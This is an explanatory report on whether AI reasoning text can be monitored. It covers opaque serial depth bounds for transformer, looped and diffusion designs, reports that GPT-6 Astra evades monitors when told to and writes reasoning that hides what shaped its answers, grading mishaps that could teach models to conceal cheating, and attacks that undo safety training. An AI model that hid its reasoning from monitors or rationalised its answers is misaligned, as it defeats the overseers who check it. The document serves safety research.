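The premise that long reasoning has to pass through text is about architecture, while the others mostly concern tasks, weights and people. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning, though they think it likely for harms that involve planning ahead and staying unnoticed. What the text means depends on how training has set the weights, and whether anyone reads it depends on budgets and staff. But these premises also depend partly on architecture, because the model has to reason in the tokens it learned from human writing, and there has to be text to read. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company can run Astra with its reasoning switched off, though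 it has no current plans to release that mode.

Even if all five premises hold, they show only that a hard task forces some of the reasoning into the text. The part that would reveal bad intent may be short enough for the model to do without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues accept this and recommend monitoring as one layer of safety among several.

### Counting hidden steps

Counting a network's layers gives a rough estimate of how much reasoning it can do without text, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what counts as a layer. A normalisation step might be its own layer or part of another, and an attention layer performs more sequential steps than a linear one.

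They instead use circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory or hardware a problem needs. A circuit splits a calculation into gates, each of which does one simple thing, such as adding two numbers, multiplying them, or applying a function to a single number. The depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates on separate paths can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the calculation would take with unlimited parallel hardware. Depth suits transformers because they do a vast number of operations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence.

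Adding four numbers, for example, takes three additions but only two levels of depth, because two helpers can each add a pair at the same time, and then one of them adds the two results. Adding $n$ numbers this way takes $\log_2 n$ levels, rounded up.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. A hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Neurons in the first hidden layer have one input each and nothing to add, so they take one level for the multiplication and one for ReLU. Those in the second have four inputs, which takes one level to multiply, two to add and one for ReLU. The output multiplies and adds but skips ReLU. The total is

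$$(1+1) + (1+2+1) + (1+2) = 9.$$

Depth is a property of the function a network computes, regardless of how the network is programmed. It is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the function. Without the size limit, a giant table listing the right answer to every input would count as a shallow circuit. Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably too hard, but any circuit of reasonable size that computes the function gives an upper bound on depth. A safety guarantee needs this upper bound to limit how long hidden reasoning can be.

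To get from depth to opaque serial depth, the assessor marks the points in the computation that people can read. In an ordinary language model, these are the input tokens and every token the model writes. If $f^u$ is the function that produces readable point $u$ from the readable points before it, then

$$\text{opaque serial depth} = \max_u \, \text{Depth}(f^u).$$

Opaque serial depth counts only the longest stretch of sequential computation between readable points. In a 10,000-token reply, that stretch is one forward pass, though the whole reply may involve far more sequential work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds on this depth for the Gemma 3 family, first by hand and then with a program that analyzes the network's code.

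| Model | Bound by hand for $T$ tokens | By hand at maximum length | By program at maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | $6036 + 10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | $8482 + 16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $11322 + 20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. The program overestimates depth by a little under 30% because it misses shortcuts that a person would spot, but it takes seconds, while the hand calculation takes hours. It needs only the model's design, so a developer can run it before training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used it on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many feedforward networks, and got a depth of 4,096. They conclude that such designs are probably shallower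 than Gemma's. The comparison is loose because their test model had only 28 layers.

### How the limit grows with the design

The Gemma figures depend on the transformer's architecture. To compare other designs, let $L$ be the number of layers, $D$ the length of the internal vectors and $T$ the number of tokens. The last column gives the rates for $L = 64$, $D = 8{,}192$ and $T = 131{,}072$. It ignores constant factors, so only the ratios between rows are meaningful.

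| Design | What the model can pass along unread | Growth of the bound | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Vectors within one forward pass | $L(\log T + \log D)$ | 1,920 |
| Recurrent network | A state handed from each token to the next | $(L+T)\log D$ | 1.7 million |
| Latent chain of thought, $N$ steps | The final vector of each step, fed back in as input | $LN(\log T + \log D)$ | 1.9 million for 1,000 steps |
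| Persistent vector memory | Vectors kept from one query to the next | No limit from $L$, $T$ and $D$ | None |

In a transformer, an unread path can go up through the layers or across to later tokens, but moving across also uses up a layer, so the path ends after $L$ layers. A recurrent network can pass its state from token to token for as long as the text lasts. This is why the bound for recurrent networks contains $T$, while the bound for transformers contains only $\log T$.

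A latent chain of thought removes the readable step. COCONUT, an experimental method from Meta, feeds the vector at the top of the network back in at the bottom, without choosing a token in between. Each such step adds the depth of a whole forward pass.

The rate for recurrent networks is a worst case. Some popular designs, such as Mamba, pass a hidden state from token to token when they run, but the same result can be computed mostly in parallel. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrusted AI systems under control, therefore rates them only moderately deeper than transformers. Someone who traced the running code would see a loop over every token and greatly overstate the depth. Measuring the function instead of the code avoids this error, but only if the assessor knows about the parallel version.

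### Which text counts as readable

The number depends heavily on which points the assessor marks as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit they have no formal definition of "readable". They suggest either testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what appears at a given point, or asking what training optimised that content to look like.

Redwood Research has developed the second idea into a rule. Text counts if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human prose, code or images, and if it contains only tokens whose meanings come from that stage. The developer must not have rebuilt the model to use the tokens as a code for other data. Training must also not adjust the weights by working backwards through the text as though it were made of continuous numbers. That would tune the text to suit the layers that use it next, so there would be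 no reason to expect a person to understand it.

Redwood deliberately made its rule independent of whether the text is legible, so text still counts as a readable point even if ordinary training gradually turns the model's reasoning into gibberish. Redwood accepts this because it lets a developer determine the depth before training starts, when there is no text to inspect. A low depth therefore supports the premise that long reasoning passes through text, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the text means what it seems to.

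For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, width $d$ and sequence length $S$, Redwood gives the approximation

$$L\,\bigl(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\bigr),$$

where the brackets $\lceil\;\rceil$ mean rounding up. The formula assumes that every layer attends to the whole text, that the feedforward networks are four times as wide as the main vectors, and that each attention head, one of the parallel units within an attention layer, handles vectors of about 128 numbers. With 64 layers, a width of 8,192 ($2^{13}$) and a length of 131,072 ($2^{17}$), the depth is

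$$64 \times (4 \times 13 + 17 + 17) = 64 \times 86 = 5{,}504.$$

If a looped transformer runs the whole stack four times before producing each token, the depth is $4 \times 5{,}504 = 22{,}016$. Redwood says no openly available model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. It estimates that depth grows by about 22% a year as developers scale up ordinary transformers. At that rate, a fourfold increase would take about seven years, but looping could achieve it in one release.

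Absolute depth figures mean little on their own. Gemma 3 1B has a depth of 1,954, 4,490 or 5,728, depending on the counting rules and how thoroughly the counter looks for shortcuts. The lowest figure is Redwood's careful count. Redwood allows each gate to do any operation on two 32-bit numbers, which is more generous than the rule Brown-Cohen and colleagues use. Redwood also found that most of the measured depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, comes from repeatedly normalising 16 numbers. This step involves no learned weights and could hardly be used to hide a plan, so Redwood treats its contribution as a flaw in the definition of depth. For models with secret designs, Redwood recommends that companies report depth as a multiple of a known model's depth, counted the same way.

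Some researchers hope to make the internal vectors readable, which would make latent reasoning less of a threat. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention the logit lens, which passes an internal vector through the model's output layer to see which words it makes most likely. In 2026, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that they could often interpret the vectors that DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model, passes between steps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues retrained a copy of a model to describe the original's vectors in plain language. Redwood Research welcomes such work but doubts that it can fully replace written reasoning, and expects it to get harder as models grow. It also warns against treating the descriptions as points where the model's own reasoning becomes readable. If training rewards descriptions that let another network reconstruct the vector exactly, the words may turn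 into an arbitrary code.

Making some of the reasoning readable is also not enough to limit hidden computation. A model might write clear text while passing vectors from step to step. The longest unread path would then run through the vectors and be as deep as it would be without the text.

### GPT-6 Astra

When *The Information* reported in September 2026 that Astra was a looped transformer, debate soon centered on how many loops it ran. The reported design resembles an academic model called Huginn, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an analysis published the next day. Such a model carries nothing extra from one token to the next, so its hidden depth grows with the number of loops and hardly at all with the length of the text. The analysis gives three or four loops as a guess for Astra.

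Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*, collected the reactions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, worried that other companies would go further even if OpenAI did not. Kahn's article also says that looped models write only their final answer in natural language. That doesn't fit Astra, whose system card prints samples of its reasoning. TNW (2026), a technology news site, noticed that people on both sides of the dispute had written the 2025 paper together; its authors include Pachocki and Kokotajlo.

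Pachocki replied that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which rules out a latent chain of thought hundreds of steps long. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Redwood thinks OpenAI's newer models may have been somewhat shallower than it. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as the model it replaced and still fit Pachocki's description.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research raised a different problem, which is that the statement is consistent with a depth "dial" that OpenAI has set low and could easily turn up. An ordinary transformer has no such dial, because any added layers must be trained. A looped model can reuse the weights it already has, so running it at greater depth may require only a new setting and perhaps a little extra training. Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI could readily run Astra at a much greater depth, whether it would then perform better, and whether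 the design makes depth natural to scale up next time. If so, a depth bound on today's Astra applies only to its current configuration, which OpenAI could change quickly.

Published models suggest that the number of loops may not be able to rise very far. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, trained with an average of 32 loops and could run 64. Ouro, from 2025, used four, and Loopie, the largest published looped model as of July 2026 with 20 billion parameters, used two. In one experiment with much smaller models, performance got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine. These figures warrant some caution because they come from a literature summary that Anthropic's Claude wrote for the analysis's author, who mostly did not check it against the papers. They are also weak evidence about models of Astra's size.

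OpenAI does not dispute that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For the system card, the company gave Astra tasks, asked a monitor questions about what it had done, and compared the answers with the truth. When the monitor saw only the reasoning text, it did worse with Astra at most text lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less, sometimes nothing, and left out evidence the monitor needed. In several tests the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared chains of equal length. In two others it remained, because the text Astra did write was a worse guide to how it reached its answers. On some health questions, for instance, a hint in the prompt changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

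Astra also has more control over its reasoning text. Testers asked models to reason under arbitrary rules, such as using only lower-case letters. In reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI treats this as an early warning sign. When instructed to evade monitoring in tests, Astra sometimes succeeded, though much less often against monitors that also had access to its actions.

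In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain the increase in control over the reasoning text, a narrower claim than some summaries suggest. Tomek Korbak, the 2025 paper's lead author, who now speaks for OpenAI's research on the subject, went further and attributed the whole fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, also points to causes other than architecture, namely better pretraining, growing skill at manipulating reasoning, and tasks that mix reasoning with conversation and tool use.

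*Astra is hard to monitor*, a long commentary on the system card, finds this hard to reconcile with the size of the drop. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the longest mathematics task Astra could complete without written reasoning, measured by the time a person would need. The commentary's author would have expected five to nine minutes from Astra's general ability. Astra reached about 30 minutes, roughly ten times the previous level, although the institute warned that it might have seen some of the problems in training. An OpenAI study in March had also found that reinforcement learning reduces a model's control over its reasoning text, but Astra's control increased during that training. Redwood says the cause is unclear and that public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it.

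By a rough calculation, the size of the jump does not rule out the architecture. The analysis of Astra's design cites earlier experiments on openly available models, in which models with 1.3 times as many layers could manage tasks twice as long without written reasoning. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, which corresponds to $1.3^{3.3}$, or about 2.4, times as many layers. This falls within Redwood's range of two to three times the depth. The match may be a coincidence, because the experiments had several confounding factors and repeating old layers probably helps less than adding new ones. Running Astra with different numbers of loops and measuring what it can do without written reasoning each time would be more informative. The analysis lists that measurement among its open questions.

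### How low the limit has to be

A cap on hidden depth makes a model safer only if dangerous reasoning needs more depth than the cap allows. Geoffrey Irving, another author of the 2025 paper, doubts that present caps are close to low enough, and calls a depth in the hundreds a "fake bound". Irving has been discussing this kind of argument with experts in circuit complexity, and they agree so far that a bound on depth achieves much only when it is very low.

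Bitonic sort, a well-known parallel method, can put 131,072 numbers in order in 153 rounds of pairwise comparisons, so a circuit of depth 5,504 has room for 35 such sorts in sequence. A real transformer could not use its depth so freely, because most of the 86 levels in each layer go into adding up long sums. But the bound alone does not rule out 35 sorts in sequence, so a guarantee based only on the bound cannot rule them out either.

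Fabien Roger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, once proposed a much higher limit, under which an AI still "primarily" relies on text if it can't perform more than 100,000 serial operations without going through text. Roger estimates that a forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 serial operations, so a model could loop about 250 times before reaching this limit. Irving thinks this is a poor definition. The experiments on layers and task length support Irving's view, because a modest change in depth was associated with a large change in what models could do unaided.

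Complexity theory gives the argument some support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result about planning in an uncertain environment where each action affects what comes next. Under widely believed conjectures, no circuit can solve all such problems if its depth grows only with the logarithm of their size. This makes it plausible that a transformer has to write out reasoning steps to do elaborate planning. But the theorem describes what happens as problems keep growing, so it can't be used to determine whether a plan for stealing a company's model weights needs a depth of 500 or 500,000, and nobody has estimated that. Until someone does, opaque serial depth works better for comparing designs than as a safety threshold. For example, an assessor could use it to find that a new model has four times the hidden capacity of the last one, and that the evidence gathered on the last one needs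 to be gathered again.

### When rewards depend on the reasoning text

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model has no direct incentive to make its reasoning look good if the grader sees only the result. But if the grader also sees the reasoning and penalises admissions of cheating, the model may learn to keep cheating without admitting it. Pachocki says that, for this reason, OpenAI has tried since its first reasoning models never to supervise the reasoning process.

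OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that they had accidentally broken this separation. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the reasoning text to the reward calculation in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected the earlier models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate fault had already exposed under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes near the end of its training. Anthropic seems to have had no clear policy on such exposure for Opus 4. Redwood adds that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on readable reasoning, so the failures weakened its argument less than they would have weakened OpenAI's.

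OpenAI found its own errors after building a system to search past training runs for them. The affected graders had scored 1.5% of the attempts in the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company concluded that exposing the reasoning to the graders had probably done little harm, because it did not measurably change their scores and the models' monitorability stayed about the same. OpenAI retrained a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the fault and found no difference, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

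Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis and says the evidence removes about 80% of the concern. A rare but important effect is still possible. Suppose a model mentions a desire for power in one in a thousand of the affected attempts, and the grader penalizes it only in those attempts. That is 15 attempts in every million (the review says 150, a multiplication error). Average scores and the general measure of monitorability would hardly change, but training runs are so large that the model might still learn to stop mentioning that one subject. Redwood puts the chance of something like this at about 3%. OpenAI showed that larger amounts of such grading did not change several other properties of the reasoning text, which is good evidence about those properties but weaker evidence about rare statements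 like these.

Both kinds of accident are easy to look for. Redwood suggests that a person could read 100 random examples of exactly what the grader receives. If a fault affected 8% of episodes, the chance of missing it this way would be $0.92^{100}$, about one in four thousand. If it affected only 0.01%, the same check would miss it 99% of the time, so rare faults need an automatic test. One such test is to change only the reasoning text and check whether the reward changes.

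Keeping graders away from the reasoning does not fully protect it. The same weights usually write both the reasoning and the answer, so training that makes answers look good can also change the written reasoning. Redwood suspects that this spillover, together with the habit of training new models on text from old ones, may matter more than the accidents did. The premise about training therefore depends on the design, in which one network does both jobs. Reasoning is also getting harder to separate from answers. Pachocki notes that a modern agent mixes its reasoning with messages to people and other AIs and with instructions to software, much of which OpenAI has to supervise.

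### Who gets to read it

OpenAI has hidden its models' raw reasoning from users since o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Pachocki says the main purpose was to protect the reasoning from pressure to look acceptable, and a secondary one was to stop rivals from training on it. Korbak and colleagues considered recommending that companies show the reasoning to everyone, so that users could report problems, but decided not to take a position. If the reasoning were public, more people would read it, but companies would have a reason to train away embarrassing passages.

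When a developer hides a model's reasoning text, it does most of the reading itself. OpenAI now monitors all use of Astra that involves tools, both internally and among customers. Outsiders see much less. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could see its reasoning for two of them. Apollo could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 for comparison. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning text showed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. Without the reasoning text, it would have had much less reason to doubt those rates.

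## Left-to-right generation and the causal mask

People who check a model's reasoning for warning signs normally assume that the model wrote the reasoning before the answer. This is true by design in most of today's leading models, because they write from left to right and the causal mask keeps each token from drawing on later ones. Filters that check a reply as the model writes it depend on the same order, as does training a model to open with a refusal.

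### What follows from the order of writing

The mask, written as $s \le t$ in the attention formula, applies in every layer. However many layers the network has, its output at position $t$ therefore depends only on tokens 1 to $t$, and that output is its prediction of token $t+1$. Multiplying the predictions gives the probability of a whole text:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

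This factorisation is a rule of probability that holds for any source of text, and it works equally well from the last token to the first. The architectural assumption is that the system actually calculates these terms, draws its tokens from left to right and never changes one afterwards.

Suppose that a model receives a prompt $x$ and writes reasoning $c$ and then an answer $a$. The factorisation becomes

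$$P(c, a \mid x) = P(c \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, c).$$

The answer does not appear in $P(c \mid x)$, so the probability of this particular reasoning is fixed before the model generates an answer. Influence can therefore run only from the reasoning to the answer. A researcher can test for that influence by editing the reasoning and letting the model answer again.

A guard such as C-SafeGen's can judge the opening of a reply before the model writes the rest, because later text won't change the opening. An early refusal also affects the rest of the reply, because the probability of every later token is conditioned on the words "I cannot help with that".

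### Planning ahead under the mask

A model can predict later tokens and prepare for them, even though the mask blocks information from those tokens. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) summarises a well-known example from Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's researchers asked for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added a line about hunger "like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, its internal vectors contained components that stood for "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed these components, the model ended the line with words such as "habit" much more often and changed the words leading up to the rhyme.

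Maar and colleagues found similar planning in 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They compared a model's average internal vector at the end of lines that rhyme with, say, "sick" and lines that rhyme with "pain". Adding a slightly magnified version of the difference at that one position changed the rhyme the model produced at the end of the next line. They also removed the last word of the second line and asked the model to fill it in without seeing the first line. The model still chose the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line must have led toward it.

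Choosing a rhyme in advance takes very little planning, and these experiments don't show that a model can prepare an elaborate deception in the same way. They do mean that a harmless opening isn't enough for a guard to rule out a harmful ending, because the model may already be planning one.

They also weaken the inference from "the reasoning came first" to "the reasoning produced the answer". The reasoning $c$ cannot depend on the answer that the sampler later draws, but it can depend on the model's own prediction of that answer. Maar and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which models nudged towards wrong answers often wrote reasoning to justify them. The written argument came before the answer, as the mask requires, but the answer must have been part of the model's computation before it wrote the argument.

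### How many tokens deep safety training goes

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) showed that safety training relied heavily on an early refusal. On a test of 330 harmful instructions, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The same model without safety training gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions. Forcing its replies to start with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the rate to 2.1%. This model could already continue a refusal, so safety training only had to teach it to begin one.

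To check whether training had taken this shortcut, the team compared the trained and untrained models at each position $k$ of a harmful reply, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{trained}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\ln \frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{untrained}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}.$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and $D_k$ is zero when the two models make identical predictions. $D_k$ was large for the first few tokens and much smaller for later ones. If those first tokens didn't contain a refusal, safety training had little effect on the rest of the reply, and the chance of harmful content rose from near zero to more than half.

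The factorisation explains how a model like this can pass an ordinary test. A harmful reply $h$ has probability $P(h_1 \mid x)\,P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$, where $h_1$ is its first token. Training can bring this product close to zero by reducing only the first factor. Suppose a model fails to open with its usual refusal in 1% of replies, and half of those replies turn harmful. The overall rate of harmful replies is then 0.5%. If the model recovered in all but 3% of those replies, the overall rate would be 0.03%, even though it failed to open with a refusal just as often.

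Qi and colleagues taught Llama to recover from a harmful start by training it on 256 harmful instructions, with replies that often began harmfully and then turned into a refusal. When a reply began with five harmful tokens, the chance that it continued harmfully fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. With forty, it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model lost little of its general usefulness.

The team also found that retraining on a harmless task could damage the opening words of a model's refusals. When they trained Llama to summarise conversations, its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Penalising changes to the first five tokens of its responses kept the rate at 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good. Training Google's Gemma on the same task barely changed its rate, even without the penalty.

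In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the shallowness. Even before safety training, a model predicts the rest of a refusal well once the reply has begun as one, so training has little left to correct. They prove that if the model gives the right next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient at that position, which determines how far training moves the weights, is at most $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ at the start of training, where $C$ limits how strongly the weights affect the model's scores. The bound is close to zero when $\epsilon$ is tiny. But they also treat probabilities of around 0.5 as high for ordinary prose, and at that level $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ equals one, so the bound does not show that training is concentrated on the first tokens. The theorem covers an idealised case, and their measurements support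 the broader tendency more loosely.

Researchers have since extended the effect of safety training further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduces training examples in stages and reports 2.7 times stronger suppression of unsafe text at tokens 20 to 100, averaged over three models. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports high divergence throughout the reply on safety prompts and low divergence on general prompts. These results are encouraging, but a large divergence shows only that training changed the model's predictions. Separate tests are needed to show that the changes made them safer.

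Reasoning models are a more complicated case because they generate reasoning before the reply. According to *First Token Matters* (2026), they tend to open this reasoning with words such as "Okay" whether or not they later refuse. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes earlier work on poorly aligned reasoning models, many of which identified a request as harmful and leaned towards refusal for most of their reasoning, then stopped doing so just before the reply.

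*ShallowDefend* (2026) deliberately puts the decision later, so the model first writes an assessment, then commits to a decision, and then replies. The effect of training peaks near the decision and fades afterwards, and overwriting the decision makes the reply safer or less safe. Safety still depends heavily on one place in the text, but the model has examined the request before reaching it.

A model's internal vectors can be used to detect a harmful reply even after the model has started writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) takes the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, inserts it partway through a reply, and reads the vectors at that point. These vectors distinguish harmful from harmless text more clearly as the reply gets longer, while the vectors at ordinary words distinguish them much less clearly. Still, *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reviews the evidence on safety training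 and calls genuinely deep alignment an open challenge.

### Writing in another order

A model need not write a text in the order people read it. In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models of 2 and 7 billion parameters to write from right to left, using an ordinary transformer and reversed text. If such a model produced a page with reasoning at the top and an answer at the bottom, it would have written the answer first, and a monitor that treated the reasoning as the source of the answer would have the order backwards.

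Yin and colleagues also report that LEDOM wrote harmful content for a prompt that would trigger safeguards in ordinary models, and they conclude that existing safeguards do not carry over to reverse generation. The evidence is weak because they give one example and describe only LEDOM's basic training on text, so it may have had no safeguards to carry over. Reverse models are also not yet competitive with ordinary ones. The larger LEDOM solved 1.7% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 16.8% for a left-to-right model trained on the same data.

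Text diffusion models are a more serious alternative. In masked diffusion, the common kind, the reply starts as a row of blanks. The network predicts all of them at once, with attention running in both directions, and the software keeps some of the predictions and leaves the other positions blank. These steps repeat until no blanks remain. The model might fill in the last word of a sentence first and then choose earlier words to fit it. In LLaDA and Dream, two openly available models of this kind, a token normally doesn't change once it is filled in, so the order of the steps plays the role that the order of positions plays in an ordinary model.

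Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, separated the effect of a sentence's position from the effect of when it is generated. They fixed a refusal sentence at different places in the reply before the model filled in the rest. In the version of LLaDA without safety training, 86.3% of replies to harmful prompts were unsafe. This fell to 7.7% with the refusal at the start and 41.9% with it three quarters of the way through. In a left-to-right model, a sentence so late in the reply could not have affected the text before it. The refusal worked better at the start, but setting it early in generation also reduced unsafe replies when it appeared late in the text.

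Wang and colleagues also found that the safety-trained LLaDA usually had a tendency to refuse, even when it replied unsafely. Refusal words appeared among its predictions in 98% of its unsafe replies, but the software fixed them in place in only 4.1%, compared with 98% of its safe replies. The researchers therefore changed the decoding to fix a persistent refusal signal early, which reduced unsafe replies without retraining.

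### DiffusionGemma

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, released in June 2026, departs further from left-to-right generation. It starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens and can change any of them at every step. When the canvas is finished, the model adds it to the prompt and starts another, so it writes a long reply from left to right in blocks.

Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, asked how much reasoning could hide between the steps. Along with the draft tokens, the model passes on a vector for each position $i$:

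$$S_i = \sum_{v} p_{i,v}\, e_v,$$

where $p_{i,v}$ is the current probability of token $v$ at that position and $e_v$ is the token's embedding vector. A position that is 60% "eight" and 40% "nine" passes on a blend of both words, which people can't read directly.

If these vectors count as unreadable, all the steps form one long hidden computation. With 48 steps, the maximum the team considered, the upper bound on opaque serial depth is 608,016. That is 28.6 times the bound of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, the corresponding left-to-right model. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which would cut its bound to about a third. If the vectors count as readable, the bound is 23,571, only 1.1 times that of the left-to-right model.

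To find out which figure is fairer, Engels and colleagues restricted the information in the vectors by keeping only the most probable tokens at each position and flattening the probabilities of all the others. The model did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science tests when they kept eight tokens per position, or only the tokens with a probability above 3%. It evidently did not need the discarded information for these tasks.

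The team then examined the remaining tokens using 800 real user prompts. Under the 3% rule, more than 85% matched or closely resembled the final word at that position or a nearby one, even at the earliest steps. The eight-token rule left many unexplained words at later steps, when the model was nearly certain of one word and the other seven were probably noise. Engels and colleagues could not rule out that some of the unexplained words carried hidden reasoning. The surviving words also kept their exact probabilities, so a monitor would need those probabilities as well as the words. The 1.1 figure is well supported for typical tasks, but it depends on treating a small unexplained remainder as harmless.

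Some of the team's examples show later text changing earlier text. In one, they asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told the model to give its answer before its reasoning. By the fourth step, its leading answer was nine. Over the next three steps, it worked out the square roots further down the canvas and changed the answer to eight, which is correct. Because later text can influence earlier text, a model could also settle on an answer first and then write reasoning above it to match.

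In another example, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate the next numbers, and then replaced it. The 3 was a necessary step in the calculation, but a monitor could have seen it only in the intermediate drafts.

Such cases did not make DiffusionGemma measurably harder to monitor. In a public set of tests, monitors learned about as much from its reasoning and answers as from Gemma 4's, even though it wrote less, which usually makes monitoring harder. But the replies in these tests spanned many canvases, and the model works from left to right between canvases. Reasoning that fits inside one canvas might be harder to follow, and Engels and colleagues expect future canvases may be larger. They also caution that their results may depend on how Google trained this model.

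### Are masked diffusion models weak or strong on safety?

Two papers seem to reach opposite conclusions. *TrustLDM* (Mo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) finds that text placed after the space for the answer can undo a diffusion model's safety training. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) finds that masked diffusion is a strong safeguard.

Mo and colleagues tested LLaDA, two of its relatives and Dream on harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. When the prompt contained only the request, at most 3% of replies were harmful. Adding one misleading sentence after the space left for the answer raised the rate to 73% for LLaDA in one test set, but only to 11% for Dream and 9% for LLaDA MoE. Even a warning about the harm raised LLaDA's rate to 36%. Mercury Edit 2, a commercial model, went from 0% to at least 70% when the team put text on both sides of the space. Even without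 added text, the harmful rate rose from about 1% for short replies to about 14% for replies of 1,024 tokens.

Lek and colleagues built LLaDA-Guard, which writes no replies for users. It judges text that already exists by hiding parts of it and checking whether the label "unsafe" or "safe" helps the model to reconstruct them better. If $m$ is the text under judgment and $r$ is the rest of the conversation, the score is

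$$s = \ln P(m \mid r, \text{unsafe}) - \ln P(m \mid r, \text{safe}),$$

and a positive score means "unsafe". The team compared it with existing guards using F1, which is high only if a guard catches most unsafe texts and raises few false alarms.

| | Mo and colleagues | Lek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model's job | Answer a user's request | Classify a finished text |
| Models | LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5, LLaDA MoE, Dream, Mercury Edit 2 | LLaDA-8B-Instruct, retrained on 40,000 labelled examples |
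| Measure | Share of harmful answers | F1, ranking of unsafe texts, reliability of confidence |
| Main result | 0–3% on plain requests, up to 73% with one sentence after the answer space | F1 of 84.91, against 84.83 for the best rival |

The results do not conflict, because a model can be easy to lead into writing something harmful and still recognise it when given the whole text. Similarly, an ordinary model's internal vectors can encode harm that its reply does not avoid. LLaDA-Guard's lead in F1 is too small to matter, and Qwen3Guard ranks unsafe texts slightly better. LLaDA-Guard's clearer advantage is that its confidence scores are more reliable, with an average calibration error of 0.0875 against 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard. It also stays accurate wherever the harmful phrase appears, while several left-to-right guards do worse when the phrase comes early in a long text.

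Both results come partly from attention that runs in both directions. This helps a guard model, which has to assess a whole text, but it makes a model that generates text vulnerable to whoever controls the text after the blank. The danger Mo and colleagues measured therefore depends on the interface. Users can't directly set the text after the blank in a chat service that accepts only a prompt, but a code editor that completes the middle of a file has to let them. A developer who tested a diffusion model only through the chat service would not know whether it is safe in the editor.

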